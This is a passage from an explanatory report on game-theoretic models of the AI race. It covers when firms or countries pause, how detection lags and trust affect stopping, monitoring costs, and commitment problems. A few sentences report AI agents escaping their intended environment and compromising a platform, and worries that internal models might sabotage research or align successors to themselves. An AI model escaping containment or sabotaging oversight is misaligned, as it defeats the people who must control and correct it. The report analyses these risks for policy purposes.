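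Ding's result also holds only if the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the rival, much as a wide gap does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Silence may also only postpone the rival's response. In the pacing model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, a rival can see a firm's internal capabilities after a deployment lag.

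## How trust and speed of detection decide whether rivals stop

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, and he said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the two as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Their remarks fit a stag hunt better, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if everyone else paused.

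In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote the same remarks and ask why firms with these preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped and how likely each thinks the other is to stop.

### Two firms that can each stop once

Two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, which is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can arrive at a rate λ, called the hazard. Both firms know λ, and it never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, as if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology that they will now never reach.

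Let α be the proportional rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and let λ be the hazard. If its rival has already stopped, the firm does better to continue while α is above λ, and to stop once λ reaches α. Suppose α is 0.5, and λ starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.4. The firm then does better to stop after 2.3 units of time, when λ reaches 0.5.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past that point. The proof works backwards:

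1. If one firm has already stopped when the hazard reaches 0.5, the other gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too.
2. If both are still advancing, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop immediately.
3. Stopping together is better for each firm than racing any further, so both stop.

In the single-round stag hunt, mutual arming was always an equilibrium because each side had to choose without seeing what the other did. Here a firm can make an irreversible move that its rival can see, which removes the mutual-arming equilibrium. The second step also depends on each firm being sure that its rival is rational.

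The race is still dangerous even if the firms stop by this point. Suppose each firm's progress also erodes the other's profits at a rate β of 0.25. If both advance, their profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, so they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.25, after 0.56 units of time. The chance of disaster is 12% by then, but 53% by the time they actually stop. They can't settle on the earlier date because if one firm stopped then, the other would keep going, and the first couldn't restart to punish it.

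Fudenberg and Koh also prove that competing firms never stop the race earlier than a monopolist would. The monopolist's stopping point and the latest competitive one are the same in this example, but they differ in a version where the firms compete for market share. Under one set of the paper's parameters, the leading firm must stop between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time. In general, the firms either stop together at the latest possible point or at different times before it.

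Some laboratory evidence suggests that people coordinate better when they can see each other's choices. Deck and Nikiforakis (2010), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, studied a game in which high effort pays off only if everyone in the group makes it. When players could watch everyone's choices in real time, almost all groups reached the equilibrium that was best for everyone. When they could watch only their immediate neighbours in a circle, they did no better than groups without any monitoring. Deck and Nikiforakis attribute this to uncertainty about how to interpret partial information. Because the players' information was incomplete rather than delayed, the experiment is weaker evidence about slow detection.

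### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag. The news arrives at a detection rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived.

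A firm that stops first is worse off during the lag, because its rival's progress keeps eroding its profits and the danger continues. To measure this loss, Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and the discount rate r at 0.1. Since the hazard is above α, a firm will stop as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. The table shows the value of each course of action as a multiple of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

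| What the firm does | What its rival does | Value | Value when ω is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races forever | Races forever | 1 ÷ (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| Stops | Never stops | 1 ÷ (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| Stops first | Stops on hearing the news | (r + ω) ÷ [r(r + λ + β + ω)] | 3.24 |
| Races until it hears the news | Has already stopped | (r + ω) ÷ [r(r + λ − α + ω)] | 5.45 |
| Stops | Stops at the same time | 1 ÷ r | 10 |

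In the first row, profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their expected value at r + λ. A firm that stops alone gives up α. If both stop, the hazard and erosion end and only discounting remains. These numbers violate the paper's condition that r must exceed α − β, but the hazard keeps all the values finite and the comparisons still hold.

If a firm is sure that its rival will stop on hearing the news, stopping first is better than racing forever when

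ω > rα ÷ (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. At that rate the news takes 15 units of time on average, although a race would end in disaster after one unit on average. The news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Even so, a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that the chance is worth taking.

When ω is below 1/15, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because neither would gain by stopping alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium. When ω is above 1/15, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer that the other stop first. At ω = 0.5, a firm's expected payoff is 5.45 if its rival has just stopped and 3.24 if it stops first. Each may therefore hold out for a while, in what economists call a war of attrition.

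Faster detection shortens the war because it reduces the advantage of stopping second, while each moment of racing remains just as dangerous. For high detection rates, Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on how long the firms keep racing past the point where they would stop if they could observe each other instantly. In the example, this limit applies when the detection rate ω is above about 18. At a rate of 100, the average overrun is at most 0.18 units of time.

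### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop after hearing the news. Now suppose that each firm may instead be a "crazy" type that never stops, and so behaves like an aggressive type. Trust, p, is the probability that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh state their results in terms of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so a trust of 20% gives odds of 0.25.

A firm that stops first gets 3.24 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it isn't, while racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping first therefore risks a loss of 0.44 for a possible gain of 2.07, and is worthwhile if the odds are at least

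(1.18 − 0.74) ÷ (3.24 − 1.18) = 0.21,

which is a trust of about 17%.

The firms could instead stop together on a date that both expect. Each would then be tempted to let the date pass, keep racing, and stop only when it had news that the other had really stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting to verify brings 5.45 instead of 10. Against a rival that never stops, it brings 1.18 instead of 0.74. Stopping on the agreed date is therefore best if the odds are at least

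(1.18 − 0.74) ÷ (10 − 5.45) = 0.096,

or a trust of about 9%. This is lower because a firm that stops on the agreed date doesn't have to wait for a rational rival to hear the news.

With ω at 0.5, the result depends on trust as follows:

- **Below 9%**, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Between 9% and 17%**, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
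- **Above 17%**, stopping together is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are no longer certain to race forever in any equilibrium.

In the highest range, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. At a trust of 50%, the actual odds are 1, so this limit is 0.21², or about 4%. If one firm were too likely to hold out forever, the other would gain by stopping first, and the holdout would then stop too once it found out. This limits each firm's probability of holding out, and the ratio is squared because both must hold out for the race to continue.

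These thresholds show when a firm should be willing to stop, but they don't show that a race will probably end well. If each firm is independently 30% likely to be rational, both are rational in only 9 out of 100 pairs. In the other 91, at least one firm never stops, and the disaster eventually happens.

### Why faster detection can help or hurt

Faster detection (a higher ω) makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. A firm therefore needs less trust to stop first. But faster detection also makes waiting to verify more attractive, because a firm that continues past the agreed date will soon learn whether its rival stopped. Stopping together therefore takes more trust.

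| Detection rate | Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 7% | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 48% | 5% |
| Instant | 0 | Only complete certainty | 4.7% |

Suppose the odds are 0.09, a trust of about 8%. When detection is slow, the firms can stop together, although they may also race forever. Once the detection rate passes 0.43, each firm would rather wait and verify that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until the rate reaches 1.79. Between those two rates, better monitoring makes a disastrous race certain, when under slower detection it was only possible. Above 1.79, one firm can stop first and the other will follow when it finds out.

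In the example, this harm is confined to a narrow range of trust, since faster detection can eliminate every equilibrium with a stop only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. The firms could not have stopped together anyway if trust were lower, and if it is higher, then as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together ceases to be an equilibrium. When the detection rate is below 0.25, the trust needed to stop together stays at 7%, because firms are then most tempted to continue only briefly past the agreed date, and the speed of detection makes no difference to a very short overrun.

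The length in months of the harmful lags, between 0.56 and 2.3 units of time, depends on how soon racing would lead to disaster. If disaster would take three years on average, the harmful lags run from about 20 months to 7 years. If it would take only three months, they run from about 7 weeks to 7 months. The same inspection system could therefore be fast enough now but too slow later, if AI began to improve itself quickly. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. According to Fortune (2026), they mentioned AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control.

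### Why so little trust is enough

In the example, the lowest trust at which any firm would stop first is 4.7% (odds of 0.049). Better detection cannot lower this threshold, because even a firm whose stop is seen instantly risks its rival never following.

Few governments or firms would take such a gamble, and the minimum trust depends heavily on how much worse the race is than a joint stop. When the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1, a joint stop is worth 10, while a race is worth only 1.18 because disaster is likely to come soon. A firm that stops alone loses just 0.44 by comparison, since its rival probably won't have long to benefit from the advantage. The minimum trust rises to 13% if the hazard is 0.6, to 16% if the discount rate is 0.5 (meaning the firms care less about the future), and to 35% with both changes.

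The minimum trust is also low because of the type of rival the model assumes. The "crazy" type keeps racing whatever happens, and the disaster eventually ruins it too. It can erode a stopped firm's profits but can't conquer the firm or impose terms on it. If being left behind by such a rival were instead as bad as the disaster, which the model values at zero, the minimum trust would be 12%. It would be 56% if being left behind were worth −10, which is as bad as a joint stop is good, and 92% if it were worth −100.

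Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments in September 2026 imply that he has very little trust in China and thinks the United States would lose a great deal by falling behind. He said that the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A threshold of 5% won't reassure someone who believes this, even if the calculation is correct for firms that care only about profits.

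A rival that wants to exploit others might also pretend to stop. The model rules this out by assuming that a firm receives news of a stop only when the stop is real. If false reports were possible, waiting for news would no longer protect a firm, and faster news would help only if it were also hard to fake.

### Unequal firms, uncertain danger and temporary pauses

The firms in the model are identical and start level, so each has the same reason to stop at the same time. But the danger in the model comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so if a leader stopped, a firm that was behind could catch up without adding any risk. That firm would have no reason to stop until it had caught up, and the leader couldn't count on an immediate response. This is a serious limitation if the model is applied to the United States and China, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest it might be.

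More firms make doubt harder to overcome. If firms observe each other instantly and have no doubt about each other's rationality, they all stop, however many there are. But if one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster, all of a firm's rivals must be willing to stop. With four rivals and the same payoffs as before, a firm needs about 47% trust in each to reach a 4.7% chance that all four would stop. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

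The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. A firm that thinks the hazard is below its own rate of gain would behave like a "crazy" type, much as a government that sees little danger in superintelligence acts as an aggressive type. Such a firm might change its mind if it saw better evidence of danger, so shared safety research could reduce some of the distrust between AI companies.

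AI companies may not have reached the stage where the trust results apply. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year. In the model, a firm facing that hazard would keep going, whatever its rival did, if progress raised its profits by more than about 1% a year. Transformer reported in January that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled since the previous summer. Revenue isn't profit, and better technology explains only part of the growth, but that growth is far above 1% a year. However, the model counts a disaster only as lost profits, and people who also valued their own lives would want to stop much sooner.

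Fudenberg and Koh consider two other ways the hazard might work. In one, it depends on how many firms are still racing. A stop is then guaranteed only once the hazard from a single firm racing alone would be high enough to make that firm stop. Suppose two racing firms create a hazard of 0.8, one alone creates 0.4, and each firm gains 0.5 from its own progress. If one firm stopped, the hazard would fall below the other's gain, so the other would keep racing.

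In the other version, the danger remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then stops only if

α ≤ λ′ ÷ (r + λ),

where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. A high but constant hazard gives no reason to stop, because stopping wouldn't reduce it. Even the growing hazard in the first example would no longer be enough. It grows at a rate of 0.4, which keeps the right side below 0.4 forever, while α is 0.5, so both firms would race until disaster. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology makes firms race longer in this version, because they have less of a future left to protect. If dangerous AI systems stay in use after development stops, this version may be closer to the truth.

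Finally, few real pauses are permanent. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. It could restart that work at any time. If firms can restart, the argument that they must stop by a definite point no longer holds. The threat to resume racing could help them stop earlier, perhaps even at the best point for both, but it could also sustain a longer race. Fudenberg and Koh left reversible stopping to later work, and in their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* firms can pause and resume whenever they like.

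## Slowing down when secret progress appears late

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) choose their speed at every moment, so they can slow down for a while and then speed up again, as most proposals for slowing AI would allow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause that either of two countries can secretly break. Both models assume that the players know each other's motives. Restraint is at risk because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival finds out.

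### Keeping level with safety

In the pacing model, two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 (full speed). Safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. The capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard may rise as the gap grows. Firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g, while firms that race go at full speed and move beyond it.

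Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25, as in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Both rates here are per year of full-speed progress. Let g be 0.5, and let firms discount future profits at 30% a year, which is above the model's required minimum of α − β, or 25%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold.

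A firm that paces gives up half a year of progress every year, which costs it 25 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival paces too, the firm gets 12.5 points back, because the rival erodes its profits more slowly. Pacing together therefore costs each firm 12.5 points a year, and both prefer it to a race if the hazard is higher than that. A firm that paces while its rival races loses the full 25 points. These two costs divide the possible hazard levels into three regions.

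| Hazard | General condition | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 12.5% a year | Only racing |
| Intermediate | Between the two cutoffs | 12.5% to 25% | Racing or pacing |
| High | λ > (1 − g)α | Above 25% | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give a firm the same value from racing. The table covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold.

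In the intermediate region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the hazard is 20% and one firm is on the threshold, half a year of full-speed progress ahead of the other. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, its rival catches up in a year. Slowing down is worth 5.1 times the leader's current annual profit if the rival then matches its pace, but only 3.8 times if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 4.0 times. The leader therefore faces something like a stag hunt, even though it knows exactly what its rival wants.

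Above 25%, a leader does better by slowing down, even if it is sure its rival will race. The leader alone sets the frontier, so it can remove the danger by itself as long as it stays ahead.

Firms can also start pacing too late. If the frontier is already past the threshold, they have to pause first while safety research catches up, and the danger continues throughout the pause. With a hazard of 20%, two evenly matched firms will wait if safety research needs less than about 15 months to catch up. With a hazard of 15%, they will wait only if it needs less than about six months, and otherwise they race forever.

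When firms can also react to each other's past conduct, the threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing above the same lower cutoff. But it can also sustain less desirable cooperation. In the example, at a hazard of 15%, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing past the threshold while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. A disaster again counts only as lost profit, so cooperation that benefits the firms may make everyone else less safe.

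### Internal models that rivals see late

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm releases each model after a fixed deployment lag L, and that its rival learns the model's capability only when it is released. They also assume that only released models produce profits or danger.

A firm that has been pacing can now race in secret. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L, until it sees the first model that breaks the pattern. If the rival then races too, both firms move at full speed and the cheater keeps its lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. With a lag of one year and g at 0.5, the lead is half a year of progress at full speed.

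With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−pL)) ÷ p + e^(−pL) ÷ q,

as a multiple of the firm's annual profit when the first secretly developed model comes out. Here p = r + λ − α + gβ is the rate at which the cheater's discounted expected profits shrink while its rival is still pacing, and q = r + λ − α + β is the rate once both are racing. Honest pacing is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)). The critical lag is the value of L at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

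At a hazard of 15%, pacing is worth 5.71. Cheating is worth 5.60 if the lag is one year and 6.16 if it is two, and it becomes worth more than pacing when the lag exceeds a critical value of about 14 months.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 12% | None |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 14% | 8 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

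When the hazard is low, shortening the lag doesn't help, because both firms would rather race even if they could see everything. When the hazard is high, a firm doesn't want to race ahead even in secret, because doing so would endanger its own profits. Transparency matters in between, where raising the hazard from 13% to 15% a year makes the critical lag almost five times as long. AI developers disagree about the danger by far more than two percentage points, so it would be hard for them to agree on how quickly they need to see each other's models.

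A short lag also only makes pacing possible. Two level firms can still end up racing whatever the lag and whatever the hazard, because neither can lower the frontier by slowing down alone. (The "only pacing" result for high hazards holds in the version without a lag, where each firm's strategy must also be its best choice in positions where one firm is ahead.)

Firms in the intermediate region may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded outside evaluator could do this, such as METR, which assesses frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also relies on outside auditors with extensive access inside the companies, including the right to test unreleased models.

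The fixed lag is a generous assumption, because a company trying to cheat could keep its best models to itself instead of releasing them on schedule. Models may also be dangerous before release. The AI Futures Project worries that models used internally for AI research might sabotage it or align their successors to themselves. If so, secret racing would endanger everyone from the start. That would make cheating less attractive, but rivals would learn of the danger only after living with it for months.

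### Why growing compute shortens the warning

In Gan's model, a following country advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leading country, for instance by training on the outputs of the leader's models or using its algorithms. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the last part of the follower's catch-up therefore depends on its own research, and catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests.

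With constant research speeds, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If a lead of six months takes 12 months to close, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%. Now suppose that the follower's own research becomes twice as fast while the gap stays the same. That halves u, and the catch-up time drops to about 8.2 months. Another doubling brings it down to 5.1.

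This is roughly what happens during a mutual pause, when both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The capability gap doesn't change, so the leader looks as far ahead as ever. But a follower that secretly restarts in the second year can put much more compute into research than one that restarts on the first day.

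The response window for a breach by the follower is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. It starts at 12 months and falls to 5.74 months by month 24. A rule requiring inspectors to detect any breach within a year would be just adequate on the first day. If the follower breached a year later, inspectors could take ten months to detect it and still meet the rule, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

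### What monitoring has to cost

Detecting cheating in time is not enough if a country would still gain from it on average. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it alone breaks the pause and gets away with it, and 0.6 if its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country would pause without monitoring.

The game runs as follows:

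1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays 27m. Both then decide whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. Inspectors discover a lone cheater at an average rate of m times a month. If they do so within the response window, the other country can restart, which leaves both with the payoffs of a race.

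A would-be cheater compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble stops being attractive once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is 2.5. For a window of w months this requires

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. But neither will accept monitoring that takes away more than it gains from the agreement. The gain is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this maximum when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would make the agreement not worth having.

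| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation can last until month 18.9. It can last only until month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its programme, and only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

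Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and extends cooperation to month 31.8. From then on the game no longer applies, though deterrence hasn't failed. The pause is due to last 36 months, so a follower that breached it would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Countries can also lengthen an agreement by making it more valuable. In the calibration, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify that research too, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a full 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk in the game, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so cooperation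 can last until month 25.5.

Deterrence in this sense offers little protection against a government that cheats anyway. With monitoring at the minimum, a breach has a 68% chance of succeeding. To reduce that to 10% on the first day, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, and each would give up about 5.2 for an agreement that gains it 1.5.

### How far to believe the dates

These dates depend on a scenario's inputs and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The AI Futures Project supplied the main physical inputs. It judged the American lead over China to be about four to eight months and thought China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The qualitative result is more robust,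 because a growing stock of compute shortens the catch-up time under any of these numbers.

How long a cheater takes to overtake the leader matters only if being overtaken does lasting harm. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, the cheating wasn't decisive. The game fits a world in which even a temporary lead is dangerous, perhaps because a country could use it for an attack.

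Which chips a cheater can use also matters. Gan assumes that the follower can secretly run its normal research programme, which grows with its total stock of compute. Rodriguez and Cox describe the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified deal between the United States and China. They report that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. If inspectors could monitor every declared site, the window would depend on how fast the hidden stock of compute grew, and it might shrink much more slowly.

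Under the same plan, the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with the stakes. However, the model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm to a government's security from transparency, which Coe and Vaynman describe. That harm would make a government accept less monitoring than Gan's limit allows, so the agreement would end sooner.

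Even cheap monitoring wouldn't be enough for a very long pause. The AI Futures Project thinks that international agreements could buy "years and potentially decades". Extending Gan's equations to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of about 1.1 months. If the leader needed longer than that to restart, it would have no response window left, however good the inspectors were. This result requires compute to grow a thousandfold in those five years, which may be more than anyone could build. Still, the calculation suggests that a long agreement needs to limit the amount of compute as well as its use. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that accumulates under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could enable a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute.

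### Where the two models disagree

The two models differ in what is hidden and how it is revealed. In the pacing model, a rival's internal capability is invisible for a fixed time and then becomes fully visible at no cost. In Gan's model, countries can see the gap at the start of the pause and the growing stock of compute, but not whether a rival is using that compute to advance. News of such use arrives at random, and the countries have to pay for it. Neither model allows false alarms. In both, restraint can survive some secrecy if the injured side learns of a breach soon enough to respond, but mutual racing remains possible even when monitoring is good enough to sustain restraint.

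The models differ on whether an adequate inspection system stays adequate. The pacing model assumes that full speed never changes, so the critical lag is the same every year and firms that can pace today can pace forever. Suppose instead that growing compute raised full speed by more than 10% and did nothing for safety research. With a hazard of 15%, the two firms in the earlier example would then prefer a race to pacing, however short the deployment lag. The pacing model would then have a time limit too, and a stricter one, because better monitoring couldn't extend it.

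Greater danger always favours restraint in the pacing model, but in Gan's game it can prevent cooperation by making the leader's threat to race less credible. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80% in the simulated scenario if they race from the start of the pause. With the scenario's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research takes 6.1 months to lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

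The disagreement depends on how dangerous it is for one side to advance alone. In the pacing model, the hazard depends only on the frontier, so a lone cheater faces all of it. Gan's baseline sets the risk at 20% when one country advances alone and 40% when both race. With the same payoff formulas and everything else unchanged, even undetected cheating would stop being worthwhile if the risk from a lone advance exceeded 34%. The threat to restart would stop being credible if the risk from a race exceeded 53%. Danger therefore undermines an agreement when a race would probably be catastrophic but a lone advance probably would not.

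The models also differ on how evenly matched the rivals should be. In the pacing model, the leader waits for its rival and then advances beside it, so cooperation settles at equality. In Gan's model, a lead gives a country time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. If the countries were exactly equal and any lead were decisive, either could win at once by cheating, and no monitoring would help. If it took a 12-month lead to be decisive, equal countries could cooperate for about a year.

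Firms that compete for customers fit the pacing model better, because a slightly better product brings slightly higher profits. Gan's assumptions are a closer match for governments that think even a short lead could decide a conflict.

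## Reassurance when the winner may gain decisive power

Instead of slowing down, the leader in an AI race could keep building powerful AI and promise never to use it to threaten its rival's survival. The rival might believe that the current government means it, but still doubt that the promise would hold once nobody could enforce it.

### Why a peaceful state may be unable to promise restraint

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why rational states may still fail to agree on one. The first is that a state may not know its rival's strength or resolve, and it can't find out just by asking because the rival has reason to mislead it. The second is a commitment problem, in which the states can't trust each other to keep an agreement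 even if neither is hiding anything. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose A and B share territory that yields an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so holding all the territory forever is worth 10. A war would destroy 20% of the territory's value and give the winner the rest. A's chance of winning is 50% this year and will be 90% from next year on. If they fight now, each can expect 4. An equal split forever would give each 5, so both prefer that to fighting now.

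But A can't credibly promise an equal split. From next year, A could expect 0.72 a year by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.5, and B could keep at most 0.28. Even if A handed over the whole territory for the first year, B would get only about 3.5 in total, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

B may attack even if A isn't hostile. As Fearon points out, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Knowing more about A's motives wouldn't prevent the attack, because B already knows them. Learning more about a rival's aims can even make war more likely. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, it concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him.

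If both states care enough about the future, B attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A rise of less than 25 percentage points would have left room for peace.

A slower rise in A's power could also prevent a war. If A's chance of winning rose to 70% next year and reached 90% only the year after, A could let B hold everything for two years. This would be worth about 4.2 to B, slightly more than it would get from a war, and 5.8 to A. A could also limit how strong it became. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. By holding its chance of winning at 83%, A could expect 6 instead of the 4 it would get from war. A leading country could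 therefore have a selfish reason to slow down even if AI carried no risk of accidents.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but once stronger it would have been tempted to press it anyway, whatever Russia's wider aims. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it was the war's only cause.

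### Four ways to make a promise costly

Patell and Guest study a rival that fears the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely. They use "trampling" to mean using that advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty. A rival that expected to be trampled might attack first. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that the risk of such a war is significant, especially because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, but a government could still go to war over a mistaken fear of one.

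In the arms models, restraint means not building a weapon. Patell and Guest use the word to mean not trampling anyone even after gaining the power to do so. They ask how the United States could make such restraint believable, and they start with four kinds of costly signal. Fearon described two of them, tying hands and sinking costs, in a 1997 article on threats. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ both in when a state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining timing and conduct in the other two ways gives the remaining signals, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs.

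| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example with a threat | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public vow to fight | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base abroad | Research on making AI systems obey that vow |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Continuing to fund the research |
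| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | Placing AI chips abroad, to be forfeited if it breaks the vow |

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. High costs of every kind made the threat more believable, but low costs helped only if they were reducible. This result is encouraging for reducible costs, but the experiments concerned threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

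### Why an aggressive state can imitate a sacrifice

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper put the four signals into a game between A, which will gain a decisive advantage, and B, which fears it:

1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. A chooses a signal of size m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c.
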